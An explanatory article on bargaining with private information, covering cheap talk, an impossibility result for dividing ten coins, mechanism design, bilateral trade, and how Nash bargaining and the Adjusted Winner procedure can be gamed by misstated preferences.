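# Cheap talk and private valuations when two parties divide a good

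## Dividing a good when each side's value is private

In economics and game theory, bargaining under private information is bargaining in which each party knows something relevant that the other does not, most often how much the good is worth to it. For example, two research groups that share a telescope might talk before they settle the schedule. Each knows how badly it needs observing nights, but not how badly the other does. If the group with the greater need says so and gets more nights, the nights go where they are worth most. But the group with the lesser need can make the same claim without penalty.

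Game theorists ask when such talk can be both truthful and able to affect the outcome. Each group must prefer to state its need honestly, knowing that the other will act on the statement, and the resulting schedule must differ from the one they would have reached without talking. When selfish parties split a single good once, the answer is mostly discouraging, and much of the interest lies in what would have to change for honest talk to make a difference.

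### Types, values and talk

Economists call what a player privately knows the player's *type*, an idea that comes from John Harsanyi. John Nash had studied games in which every player knew the others' preferences. Harsanyi, according to his Econlib biography, dropped that assumption and let each player be one of several types, where a type fixes both what the player wants and what odds the player gives to the others' types. So a player bargains without knowing the rival's type, but with beliefs about how likely each type is.

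A value is *private* when it depends only on the player's own type, so that the player knows it before anyone speaks. It is *interdependent* when it also depends on what the other side knows. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives two examples of interdependent values, a used car whose seller may know how reliable it is and an oil tract whose buyer may hold survey results that bear on its value to the seller. A player may learn from the rival what the good is worth to the player when values are interdependent, but only how much the rival wants it when values are private.

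*Cheap talk* means messages that take no money or effort to send, bind no one and cannot be verified when sent. If one group sharing a telescope tells the other, "We need the nights more than you do," that is cheap talk. Costly signals and verifiable disclosure are closely related. A person sends a costly signal by taking an action so expensive or laborious that someone of another type would not find it worth imitating. Michael Spence made the idea famous with education. The telescope group would send such a signal by spending two months on a detailed observing plan that only a group in real need would bother to write. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker may keep quiet but cannot lie, as when the group shows the other a dated letter from its funder. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) traces this approach to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

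In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain that cheap talk affects payoffs only through people's responses to it. They imagine a firm that must place an applicant, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. The firm wants able people in the demanding job and less able people in the other. Sally knows her ability, but the firm initially thinks high and low ability equally likely. If her ability is high, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, and if it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. She tells the firm her ability, and the firm believes her because lying would get her the job she does not want. But if the demanding job also gave her 2 when her ability was low, perhaps because it pays better and nobody checks her work closely, Sally would claim high ability whatever her ability was, and the firm could learn nothing from the claim.

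Sally's honest answer and the firm's trust in it form a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, the usual solution for games played in stages by players with private information. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available given the player's beliefs and what the others do, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For example, a firm that hears "my ability is high" must conclude that the applicant is able if only able applicants say it, but must stay at even odds if every applicant does. A game can have several such equilibria, and one of them is always a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to types and listeners ignore them.

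### Ten coins

In a simple example, two players must divide ten coins, which are tokens whose worth depends on who holds them. Each player's value per coin is either 1 or 10, with equal probability and independently of the other player's value. The values are private, so each player sees only their own. A player's payoff is their value per coin times the number of coins they receive, so six coins are worth 60 to a player with value 10 and 6 to a player with value 1.

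The players first learn their values and exchange messages. Each then asks for some number of coins without seeing the other's request. No money changes hands, and neither player can promise a favour in return. Payoff rises linearly with the number of coins, so a player is indifferent between five coins for certain and an even chance of ten or none.

Something must turn the two requests into shares, and in this example it is the *proportional rule*. A player who asks for p coins against a rival who asks for r receives

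10p / max(10, p + r)

If the two requests add up to ten coins or fewer, each player gets what they asked for, and any coins left over go to nobody. With requests of 3 and 4, for example, three coins are lost. If the requests add up to more than ten, the rule scales both down in proportion, so requests of 10 and 5 give the first player about 6.67 coins and the second about 3.33.

The rule comes from research on artificial agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) adopted it from earlier work by Duque and colleagues because it needs no explicit agreement. Every pair of requests yields a payoff, so a learning agent gets feedback in every round. Their game Trust-and-Split also uses the values 1 and 10, but there a player's value depends on both players' private information.

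### What honest talk could add

A player gets more coins by asking for more, whatever the rival asks for. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both ask for all ten, which is called *greedy play*. The rule then gives each player five. Five coins are worth 50 to a player with value 10 and 5 to a player with value 1, so each can expect 27.5 before learning their value.

Now suppose the coins go to whichever player values them more, with an even split when the values are equal. The four combinations of values are equally likely, and the payoffs are as follows.

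| Values of the two players | Payoffs under greedy play | Payoffs if the higher value gets the coins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 10 and 1 | 50 and 5 | 100 and 0 |
| 1 and 10 | 5 and 50 | 0 and 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Average | 27.5 each | 38.75 each |

Honest talk could add at most the difference, 11.25 per player. All of it comes from the two middle rows, where the players' values differ, since greedy play does no harm when the values are equal. In those rows, greedy play leaves five coins with the player who values each at 1. Moving them to the other player raises the joint payoff from 55 to 100. This gain of 45 arises half the time and the two players share it, so it averages 11.25 each.

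Calling the second plan efficient and greedy play wasteful requires some care. In the standard sense (Pareto efficiency), an outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative would make both parties better off. Once the values are fixed, every division that hands out all ten coins is efficient in this sense, including five coins each between a player with value 10 and a player with value 1. The players cannot pay each other for coins, so any coin that one gains the other loses.

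The case against greedy play rests on a comparison made before either player knows their own value. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is judged and whether people's incentives are taken into account. In the coin example, support for the plan depends on whether the players know their values. Beforehand, both prefer the plan, which gives each an expected 38.75. Afterwards, a player who has drawn 10 likes it even more, expecting 75 rather than the 50 from greedy play. A player who has drawn 1 would rather abandon the plan, expecting 2.5 from it and 5 from greedy play.

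### Two temptations

Suppose a trustworthy mediator offers to run the better plan by asking both players in confidence for their values and dividing the coins accordingly. A low-value player who expects the rival to be honest gets an average payoff of 2.5 by telling the truth. Claiming a value of 10 would bring five coins if the rival also reports 10 and all ten if the rival reports 1, for an average payoff of 7.5, three times as much. A high-value player has no such reason to lie, since claiming a value of 1 would reduce the expected payoff from 75 to 25.

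The plan therefore fails *incentive compatibility*, the condition that no type gains by acting as another type would. The first temptation is to misstate one's value, which under this plan means exaggerating it.

Without the mediator, players have a second temptation, which is to ask for too many coins even after both have reported their values truthfully. Suppose one player has value 10 and the other has value 1. For the coins to go where they are worth more, the low-value player must ask for none. But if that player asks for ten while the rival also asks for ten, the low-value player gets five coins and a payoff of 5 instead of nothing. The temptation remains when the values are equal. If both players are supposed to ask for five, one who asks for ten gets about 6.67 coins, which gives a high-value player a payoff of 66.7 instead of 50.

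The temptation to lie about one's value and the temptation to make greedy requests can each exist without the other. An arbitrator with the power to impose a division eliminates greedy requests, but a low-value player still does better by lying to the arbitrator. If both players could see each other's values, neither could lie about them, but the low-value player would still gain by asking for everything. In practice, some of the language models that Piche and colleagues trained to maximize their own reward disclosed their private information honestly and then asked for all the coins.

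Mechanism design theory studies how rules and institutions can cope with private information. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a mediator who collects reports and then recommends actions. Getting people to report honestly is the problem of adverse selection, and getting them to follow the recommendation is the problem of moral hazard. Myerson calls a plan incentive compatible if honesty and obedience together form an equilibrium.

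By the *revelation principle*, any equilibrium of any institution, even one in which players lie, has an equivalent mediated plan in which everyone is honest and obedient. In the proof, the mediator works out what lies each player would have told and tells them on the player's behalf, so no player has a reason to lie to the mediator. Examining the honest plans is therefore enough to find out what talk and requests can achieve in a given situation.

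Truthful reporting is easier to induce when the parties can exchange money, but it is still difficult. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator proposes trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at a price halfway between the two reports. A seller who values the object at 0 expects a profit of 30 from telling the truth and 45 from claiming 80, so this plan also fails to induce honesty.

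Myerson removes the incentive to lie with two adjustments, both for cases in which only one side is eager to trade (a seller who values the good at 0 or a buyer who values it at 100). The price moves in favour of the eager side, whose margin rises from 10 to 20, and the trade goes through with probability 5/6 instead of for certain. The eager seller then expects 33.33 from telling the truth and the same from lying. As a result, a trade that would have benefited both sides fails to happen one time in twelve. The ten-coin game has no price to adjust, so a low-value player who steps aside gets nothing for it, which makes the first temptation harder to remove.

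### Where the question comes from

Research on this problem draws on theories of communication and bargaining that took shape in the early 1980s, after Harsanyi had supplied a general model of games with private information in 1967 and Leonid Hurwicz had introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. They found that in equilibrium the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and reveals more when the two parties' preferences are closer. In bargaining, an owner who asks slightly more for a piano than it is worth to her loses only sales that would have earned her next to nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) explains. Buyers offer slightly less than the piano is worth to them for the same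 reason. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller cannot be sure that trade is worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement that pays for itself can secure every worthwhile trade. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best arrangement captures 84 percent of the possible gains, according to Ausubel and colleagues. A simple exchange of simultaneous offers, which Chatterjee and Samuelson also analysed in 1983, can reach that figure. In 1989 Farrell and Gibbons, and separately Matthews and Postlewaite, combined the two subjects by studying bargainers who talk before they make offers, and showed that the talk can matter.

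Interest has since spread to software. Piche and colleagues point out that language models now act as agents in tasks such as online purchases, and that new protocols let these agents deal directly with one another, possibly across organizations. Developers, however, have mostly trained them as if everyone else were a fixed part of the environment. They describe how crawlers collecting training data competed for the contents of small code-hosting sites and knocked some offline, though nobody had intended an attack. The crawlers did not need to negotiate, but an agent that bargains for its owner may hold a valuation that the other side's agent cannot observe, and it can claim any valuation with almost no effort.

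## Why a claim of high value carries no weight in a single split

A player who says "each coin is worth 10 to me" may be telling the truth without giving the rival any reason to believe it, and even a rival who believes it may take just as many coins as before. A message is *truthful* if it matches the speaker's type, *informative* if it changes what the listener believes about that type, and *influential* if it changes the division.

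A message can be truthful, informative or influential without being all three. If every player claims a value of 10, about half the claims are true, but the rival learns nothing because both types say the same thing. If high-value players always say "1" and low-value players always say "10", every message is false, yet a rival who knows the custom learns the value exactly. If both players state their values honestly and then ask for all ten coins, their messages are truthful and informative but not influential. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) draws the same distinction between informative talk, where the listener's beliefs vary with the message, and influential talk, where the listener's actions do.

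### What the speaker wants the listener to believe

Farrell and Rabin judge whether a statement deserves belief by asking what the speaker wants the listener to think. They call a type *self-signalling* if the speaker wants to pass for that type exactly when she is that type. In their example, Sally is applying for a job. If she wants the demanding job when her ability is high and the undemanding one when it is low, both types are self-signalling. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, neither type is self-signalling, because a less able Sally would also want to pass for able.

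Talk can be useful even when interests partly conflict. In another version of the example, Sally's ability lies on a continuous scale and her pay rises with the firm's opinion of it. She would like the firm to overrate her a little, but not so much that she lands in a job she cannot handle. Exact statements are useless here, because the firm would discount them and she would inflate them to compensate. Broad categories can still work if she can exaggerate only by claiming a category that is too high for her. In the ten-coin game, exaggeration never goes too far, because a player can never end up with too many coins. If a claim of 10 brings more coins than a claim of 1, a low-value player also gains by claiming 10.

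Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is an equilibrium in which the firm ignores her. If high and low ability are equally likely, the firm expects 1.5 from giving her the undemanding job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one, so it always chooses the undemanding job. Since her words don't affect that choice, she may as well pick them at random, and if she does, the firm is right to ignore them. The definition of equilibrium doesn't tie words to their usual meanings either, so Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the firm knew the code.

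Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd when Sally would only hurt herself by lying to the firm about her ability. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, so the firm should believe Sally when she says "My ability is high." On this view, cheap talk can fail because the listener doubts the speaker, but not because the listener refuses to understand plain words. A shared language can't make the efficient plan work in the coin game, because that plan is not an equilibrium. If it were, a shared language might be enough to move the players to it from babbling.

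### Honest words and greedy requests

Under the proportional rule, only the requests determine the division, so talk can matter only by changing what somebody asks for. As long as a request for p coins fits with the rival's request for r, each extra coin in it brings an extra coin. Once the two no longer fit, the player's share of 10p/(p + r) rises with p at the rate

10r / (p + r)²

This is positive whenever r is positive, and if r is zero, every request up to ten fits. Asking for all ten is therefore strictly dominant, meaning it beats every smaller request whatever the rival does.

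The player's beliefs about the rival's value don't affect this calculation. A player asks for ten coins whether they are sure the rival's value is 10 or sure it is 1. Honest declarations can be part of an equilibrium, but so can lies and silence, and in every case each player gets five coins. Players lose nothing by being honest because their rivals don't act on what they say.

A promise to ask for less carries no weight either. Farrell and Rabin test whether a statement about what the speaker will do is *self-committing*, meaning that being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. In their example, two partners each choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but if only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. "I will work hard" fails the test because the speaker does better by slacking, whatever the partner believes or does.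 "I will ask for nothing, because you need the coins more" fails for the same reason.

Greedy requests result from this particular rule, though, and an arbitrator could eliminate them. A cleverer rule or a longer conversation might let claims of high value affect the split.

### Equal shares for every type

Suppose the players may exchange any number of messages in any order, with or without a mediator, and any rule may turn their words and requests into shares, even one that throws coins away. For any equilibrium of such a procedure, let X(v) be the number of coins that a player with value v expects to receive, averaged over the rival's types and any randomness. The player's expected payoff is then v · X(v).

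Now let the player with value v behave throughout as the same player would with value w, sending the same messages, reacting in the same way to the rival's and making the same request. The rival cannot tell the difference, so the imitator expects X(w) coins, worth v · X(w). In equilibrium, imitation must not pay in either direction:

v · X(v) ≥ v · X(w)

w · X(w) ≥ w · X(v)

Both values are positive, so we can divide the first line by v and the second by w. The first then gives X(v) ≥ X(w) and the second X(w) ≥ X(v), and both can hold only if X(v) = X(w). A player expects the same number of coins at every value. (A value of exactly zero would be an exception, because such a player does not care about coins and might as well step aside.)

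In the ten-coin example, a player who expects to receive X coins whether they value each coin at 1 or 10 has an expected payoff of 5.5X, since 5.5 is the average of the two values. The two players' expected shares add up to at most ten coins, so their expected joint payoff cannot exceed 55, which greedy play already yields. Giving the coins to the player with the higher value would yield 77.5, but the players cannot gain any of the extra 22.5 by talking.

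The closest published result is in *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022). They study a decision-maker who must side with one of two factions, each of which wants to win regardless of the facts. They prove that under any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium, each faction's expected chance of winning does not depend on what it knows or reports.

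The decision-maker can still use the reports. In one of their schemes, for factions with two equally likely types each, the decision-maker sides with one faction if the two reports match and with the other if they differ. An arbitrator could divide the coins the same way, giving all ten to the first player when the reported values match and to the second when they differ. Each player expects five coins whatever they report, so both are willing to be honest, but only because they are indifferent. Although the reports now decide who gets everything, the average joint payoff is 55 again, because the payoff is 100 when both values are 10 or only the second player's is, and 10 otherwise.

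Honest talk can change who gets the coins, but on average it cannot shift them towards the player who values them more. Kattwinkel and colleagues trace such failures to *additivity*. Moving a coin from the second player to the first changes the joint payoff by the first player's value minus the second's, and neither value alters the effect of the other. They show that a decision-maker whose payoff has this form gains nothing from consulting the parties.

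Reports can help a decision-maker whose goal is something other than maximizing total value. In the leading example, each faction privately knows the merit of its own option, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants the better option but does not care how much better it is. The best scheme picks the option with the higher reported merit unless the two reports differ by more than one half, in which case it picks the other. Each faction wins half the time whatever it reports, and the decision-maker chooses correctly in 75 percent of cases. A decision-maker who cared about the total merit of the chosen options would do no better with this scheme than by tossing a coin, because the wrong choices are rarer than the right ones but involve larger gaps, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

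### What each premise does

The equal-shares proof does not use the values 1 and 10, the even odds or the proportional rule, but it does require the following.

1. A player's value only multiplies the number of coins, which is why v and w cancel. Two types who both welcome more coins can still disagree about risk. If one needs five coins and has no use for more, while the other has no use for fewer than ten, the first will choose five for certain and the second an even chance of ten or none. Neither has a reason to lie about which it prefers.

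2. Disagreement is worth zero to every type. If the talks could collapse and leave each player with a fixed sum, part of the payoff would no longer scale with the player's value. A sum of 4 is as good as four coins to a low-value player but only as good as 0.4 of a coin to a high-value one, so the two would not weigh the risk of collapse alike.

3. There is only one good, so a single number, X(v), sums up what a type gets. With two goods, a player could give up some of one for more of the other, and types could differ over which exchange they liked. Money counts as a second good here, which is how the payments in Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller could induce honesty.

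4. Players know their own values. If values were interdependent, it would matter in which circumstances the coins arrived as well as how many did, and the payoff would not reduce to v times an expected share.

5. The types are independent, so a player holds the same beliefs about the rival at either value, and imitation brings exactly X(w) coins. Suppose instead that exactly one player has value 10 and both know this. An arbitrator could give nine coins to the player who claims 10 and one to the player who claims 1, and destroy all ten if the claims agree. Honesty is then the best reply to honesty, and the joint payoff is 91. The threat to destroy coins is essential. Where one side's gain is always the other's loss, Kattwinkel and colleagues find that correlation between the types can only shrink the set of schemes that induce honesty.

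6. The players are selfish. Someone who disliked lying, or cared how the rival fared, would pay a price for imitation that the two inequalities leave out.

7. The players divide the good once. They may talk for as long as they like beforehand, but an imitator never has to face the rival again.

8. Nothing is verifiable, so a low-value player can produce every message that a high-value player can. That would not hold for evidence such as the telescope group's letter from its funder.

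### A buyer, a seller and one good

Once money can change hands, the equal-shares argument no longer applies, because a buyer with a high value will pay more for a better chance of getting the good. Talk may still be useless. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) consider a seller who privately knows her cost and a buyer who privately knows his value. They take turns sending messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then the seller posts a binding price, which the buyer accepts or rejects.

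In their example, the buyer values the good at $100 with probability 0.05, at $50 with probability 0.30 and at $10 with probability 0.65. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.40 and zero otherwise. Without talk, the seller's best price is $50 at either cost. A buyer who values the good at $10 then never gets it, even when the seller's cost is zero.

Suppose the buyer offers to say "A" if his value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. If the seller trusts him, her best price after "B" is $50. After "A", her best price is $100 if her cost is $40 and $10 if her cost is zero. Both sides would gain from this arrangement.

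| Expected amounts | No talk | Buyer keeps to the code | The $50 buyer says "A" and the seller believes him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | $11.90 | $15.60 | $7.20 |
| Buyer's surplus | $2.50 | $2.70 | $9.90 |
| Total | $14.40 | $18.30 | $17.10 |

This fails because the buyer who values the good at $50 gains by lying. If he says "B", he pays $50 and gains nothing. If he says "A", he has a 60 percent chance of paying only $10, for an expected gain of $24. The other two types have no reason to lie. A $100 buyer expects to gain $54 from "A" and $50 from "B", and a $10 buyer gains nothing from either. But a seller who foresees the $50 buyer's lie expects every buyer to say "A" and goes back to charging $50.

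Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that talk makes no new equilibrium payoffs possible, whatever code the parties use. For every equilibrium with talk, there is another in which the messages reveal nothing and every type of buyer and seller expects the same payoff. The result holds for any finite number of possible values and costs, any number of rounds, and strategies that involve chance.

The proof begins with the buyer's last message. The seller has no reason to post any price except one of the buyer's possible values or a price so high that it amounts to a refusal to sell. Suppose message Z makes some price more likely than message Y does, and Y has no advantage at lower prices. Working up from the lowest value, the proof shows that every buyer with a value above that price then prefers Z and never sends Y. A seller who hears Y can therefore rule those buyers out and has no reason to post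 the higher prices aimed at them.

It follows that messages can differ only in that some lead high-cost sellers to refuse to sell when they would otherwise have named a price. One message is therefore at least as good as any other for every buyer. A seller who refuses to sell earns nothing, so she loses nothing by treating every message as if it were that one. Since the buyer's last message then has no effect, the seller's message before it has no purpose either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier message, back to the start of the conversation.

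As with the arbitrator who matched reports, the buyer's message can influence the seller without changing anyone's payoff. In a smaller example, her cost is 1 and his value is 0 or 2. She charges 2 if he says his value is 2 and refuses to sell if he says it is 0. A buyer with value 0 would not have paid 2 anyway, so everyone's payoff is the same as if she had posted a price of 2 and ignored the message.

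This theorem covers only talk followed by a price that the seller sets alone, while the coin result covers every procedure two players could use. That restriction helps reconcile the theorem with Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in which both sides name a price after talking and the talk can affect who trades. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser also construct examples in which talk helps, in settings with several goods, several units of one good, interdependent values or repeated sales.

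### When every type wants the same response

Similar reasoning applies to talk between potential enemies. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models a meeting between members of two groups, where one may send the other a private message before both choose peace or conflict. Some groups want peace if they can trust the other side, and others always attack. Both kinds of sender gain when the receiver is more likely to choose peace, the first because it wants peace and the second because it wants an easy target. If one free message made the receiver more likely to choose peace than another, every sender would send it, so the receiver can't learn anything from a free message.

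Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also argue that a reassuring message would be partly informative if sending it lowered different senders' payoffs by very slightly different amounts. Their construction has a gap, because when these reductions are small, the sender who offers reassurance then chooses conflict, and a receiver who foresaw that would have no reason to be peaceful.

The impossibility depends on senders strictly preferring one message to another. A sender who always wants the same thing may still be indifferent between two messages, and then the messages can convey information. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 percent sure that it is the good one. Regardless of which reform is good, the think tank gets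 2 if the second passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does.

If the lawmaker trusted the think tank to name the good reform, the think tank would always name the second. Suppose instead that it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and also one time in three when the first is good. A lawmaker who hears "pass the second" is then exactly 75 percent sure that the second is good, and is content to toss a coin between passing it and doing nothing. That gives the think tank an average of 1, the same as it gets by recommending the first reform, which the lawmaker passes for certain. Because its favourite recommendation is less convincing, the think tank gains nothing by departing from this rule. With no information, the lawmaker would have passed nothing.

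Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, had reached a related conclusion for experts who report on several matters at once. These experts can always make credible comparisons, such as "this product is better than that one", because they can exaggerate the merits of one item in a comparison only by playing down another. Lipnowski and Ravid extend this reasoning to show that an informative equilibrium exists whenever there are at least three possible states of the world, although the listener may not act on what they learn.

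It is harder to say how far to rely on equilibria that require exact indifference. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's class of games, no equilibrium with meaningful talk survives if the listener is slightly unsure of the speaker's preferences. The paper also shows that, with two possible states, some equilibria disappear when the speaker's preferences depend even slightly on the state. The arbitrator's matching rule for the coins is just as fragile, because a player who thought the rival slightly more likely to have value 10 than value 1 would no longer be indifferent between the two reports.

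A shared ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine whether talk can inform. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, give conditions that depend less on whether speaker and listener rank the possible actions alike than on how much their payoffs change with the facts. Both factors make informative talk unlikely in the coin game. Players of both types want more coins, and because their values only multiply the number of coins, they also rank all gambles over coins the same way.

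The think tank and the lawmaker also share an interest, since both would rather see a good reform pass than none. In the coin game, by contrast, once the players hand out all ten coins, every coin that one gains the other loses. Communication similarly stops helping in Lipnowski and Ravid's example when there is only one reform to consider. The think tank then wants that reform passed whatever its merits, so it would always send whichever message made passage most likely, and neither side can do better than with no information.

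## How the division rule shapes exaggeration and understatement

The equal-shares proof shows that an arbitrator who divides the ten coins according to what the players declare cannot, on average, give more coins to the player who values them more. It doesn't show which lies the players will tell, because that depends heavily on the division rule. Players can gain by claiming a high value under some rules, and by hiding a dislike of risk or understating their interest in the good they want most under others.

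### Claims that turn into coins

Suppose the arbitrator divides the coins in proportion to the declared values, so a player who declares s against a rival who declares r receives 10s/(s + r). This *proportional-claims rule* is like the earlier proportional rule but uses declared values instead of requests. If both players were honest, a player with value 10 would get 9.09 coins against a rival with value 1, and each player's average payoff would be 36.70, not far below the 38.75 from giving every coin to whoever values it more.

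A higher declaration always brings more coins. If the players may declare anything from 1 to 10, a low-value player who declares 10 instead of 1 gets 9.09 coins instead of 5 when the rival declares 1. When the rival declares 10, the player gets 5 coins instead of 0.91. The gain is 4.09 coins in both cases, so the player doesn't need to guess what the rival will declare. Both types declare 10, so each player gets 5 coins and the arbitrator learns nothing. Without the upper limit there would be no equilibrium, because each player could always gain by declaring a larger number.

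A *highest-claim rule*, like the mediator's plan described earlier, gives all ten coins to the player who declares more and splits them evenly after a tie. Again everyone ends up declaring 10. The two rules differ more when values can lie in between. If a player with value 3 faces a rival who declares 5, declaring 4 instead of 3 raises the player's share from 3.75 coins to 4.44 under the proportional-claims rule. Under the highest-claim rule, declaring 4 still wins no coins, while declaring 6 wins all ten. A small exaggeration is therefore useless if it still falls short of the rival's claim, so the safest exaggeration is to declare 10.

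### A rule that ignores scale

John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 is immune to this kind of exaggeration. It picks the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the players value each coin at v and w, disagreement leaves both with nothing and the first player gets x coins, the product is

v · x · w · (10 − x) = vw · x(10 − x)

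The values only multiply the whole expression, so it peaks at five coins each whether a player declares a value of 1, 10 or a million. Nash intended this. One of the axioms behind his solution, invariance, requires that the outcome not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility (Rasmusen, *Bargaining*, 1999).

The arbitrator achieves this immunity by ignoring how much each player wants the coins, but as a result the players do no better than under greedy play.

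### Hiding a dislike of risk

The Nash solution does depend on the shape of a player's utility function, which has so far been a straight line. Let x coins be worth x^a to the first player and y coins be worth y^b to the second, with both exponents above 0 and no higher than 1. An exponent of 1 gives the original game. With an exponent of 0.5, four coins are worth only twice as much as one, and the player would accept 2.5 coins for certain instead of an even chance of ten or none. Economists call such a player risk-averse and the utility function concave, because each additional coin adds less utility than the one before.

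The product to maximize is now x^a · (10 − x)^b. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = b/(10 − x), so the first player's share is

x = 10a / (a + b)

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the first player gets 3.33 coins by reporting honestly. Each extra coin adds less to this player's utility than the one before, so further coins raise the product more if they go to the other player. If the first player declares an exponent of 1 instead, they get five coins, and their true utility rises from 1.83 to 2.24.

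This formula is the proportional-claims rule with exponents in place of declared values, so each player declares the highest exponent allowed. Crawford and Varian studied the problem in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979). Kıbrıs reports in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) that a player's best strategy, whatever the other side does, is to declare the least concave utility function that fits the player's ranking of the outcomes. For a single good, that function is a straight line, and the good is split equally.

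In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) questions why players who lie about their attitude to risk would go no further than claiming to be neutral. Gómez's model also lets them claim to enjoy risk, and a coin toss decides who takes everything if their declarations are too extreme to allow a well-defined compromise. The model then no longer predicts a single outcome. When the true exponents are 0.5 and 1, the first player can receive anything from 2.5 to 5 coins in equilibrium. Outside that range, one of the players would prefer the coin toss.

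This spread arises because the Nash solution always gives each player at least half of what that player says the whole is worth. If the second player declares that 7.5 coins are worth half as much as ten, any compromise must give that player at least 7.5. A first player with an exponent of 0.5 may as well accept the remaining 2.5, which are exactly as good as the toss. The player who can commit to a declaration first therefore has the advantage. The equal split depends on an arbitrator who refuses certain claims, and Gómez points out that this restriction favours the more risk-averse player, who has more room to lie.

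### Playing down the good one wants

When the players divide several goods, a player can gain by understating. Brams and Taylor designed a procedure for two people called Adjusted Winner, which couples have used in divorce settlements. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. Each player spreads a fixed number of points, say 100, over the goods. Each good initially goes to the player who gave it more points. If one player is then ahead on points, that player hands over goods until the totals are equal, splitting one good if necessary. The transfers start with the good on which the two players' points are closest in ratio.

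When the procedure divides a single good, both players put all 100 points on it and each gets half, so the scale of their valuations doesn't affect the division, just as under the Nash solution. With two goods, suppose player 1 truly values A at 70 and B at 30, while player 2 values A at 40 and B at 60 and declares these values honestly.

| Player 1 declares (A, B) | Player 1 receives | True payoff of player 1 | True payoff of player 2 |
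|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 (the truth) | 91% of A | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| 41, 59 | All of A and 16% of B | 74.8 | 50.4 |
| 39, 61 | 83% of B | 24.8 | 50.4 |

If both are honest, player 1 wins A, player 2 wins B, and player 1 leads by 70 to 60. Player 1 then hands over one eleventh of A, which evens the totals at 63.6. In the second row, player 1 has moved 29 points from A to B. Player 1 still wins A, by 41 to 40, but now appears to trail by 41 to 60, so player 2 has to hand over part of B.

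The lie works best when player 1 nearly copies player 2's points. As the declaration for A falls towards 40, player 1's payoff climbs towards 75, but below 40 player 1 wins the wrong good, as in the last row. A player who doesn't know the rival's exact points can guard against this with a safety margin and still keep most of the gain. If player 1 knew only that player 2 had given A either 40 or 45 points, declaring 46 for A and 54 for B would bring 73.7 or 72.5 respectively, compared with 63.6 or 60.9 from honesty.

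Aziz and colleagues show that an honest player gets at least half of the total by their own valuation, whatever the other player declares, so a liar can take only the part of player 2's share above 50 points. When both players are free to lie, the usual procedure may have no exact equilibrium, since each player can gain by declaring points slightly closer to the other's. An approximate equilibrium always exists in which one player tells the truth and the other declares almost the same points. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, exact equilibria exist, and the players' combined payoff in them is at least three quarters of the optimum.

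### Conceding what one never wanted

Negotiators can use much the same tactic without assigning points. A party pretends to want something it hardly cares about, gives it up with apparent reluctance and asks for a real concession in return. Suppose an employer wants a new recruit to start in June, which also suits the recruit. If she says she had hoped for September and then gives way, she can ask for a higher salary as compensation, even though she sacrificed nothing. Player 1 does the same by putting 59 points on B. Player 1 "gives up" most of B and keeps all of A instead of handing over part of it.

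The tactic needs at least two issues, one to concede and one to gain on in return, so it cannot be used when dividing ten identical coins. It also carries the risk in the last row of the table, because the employer may reply that September is fine. Gómez mentions a simpler form of understatement, in which a buyer who would pay a high price pretends to be uninterested to get a better deal.

Players can also gain by feigning interest under the Nash solution, even though rescaling a player's declarations doesn't change the division. If player 1 values A at 70 and B at 30, player 2 values them at 40 and 60, and both declare honestly, player 1 gets A and player 2 gets B, for payoffs of 70 and 60. If player 1 instead declares 41 for A and 59 for B, player 1 also gets about 15 percent of B, which raises player 1's payoff to 74.6.

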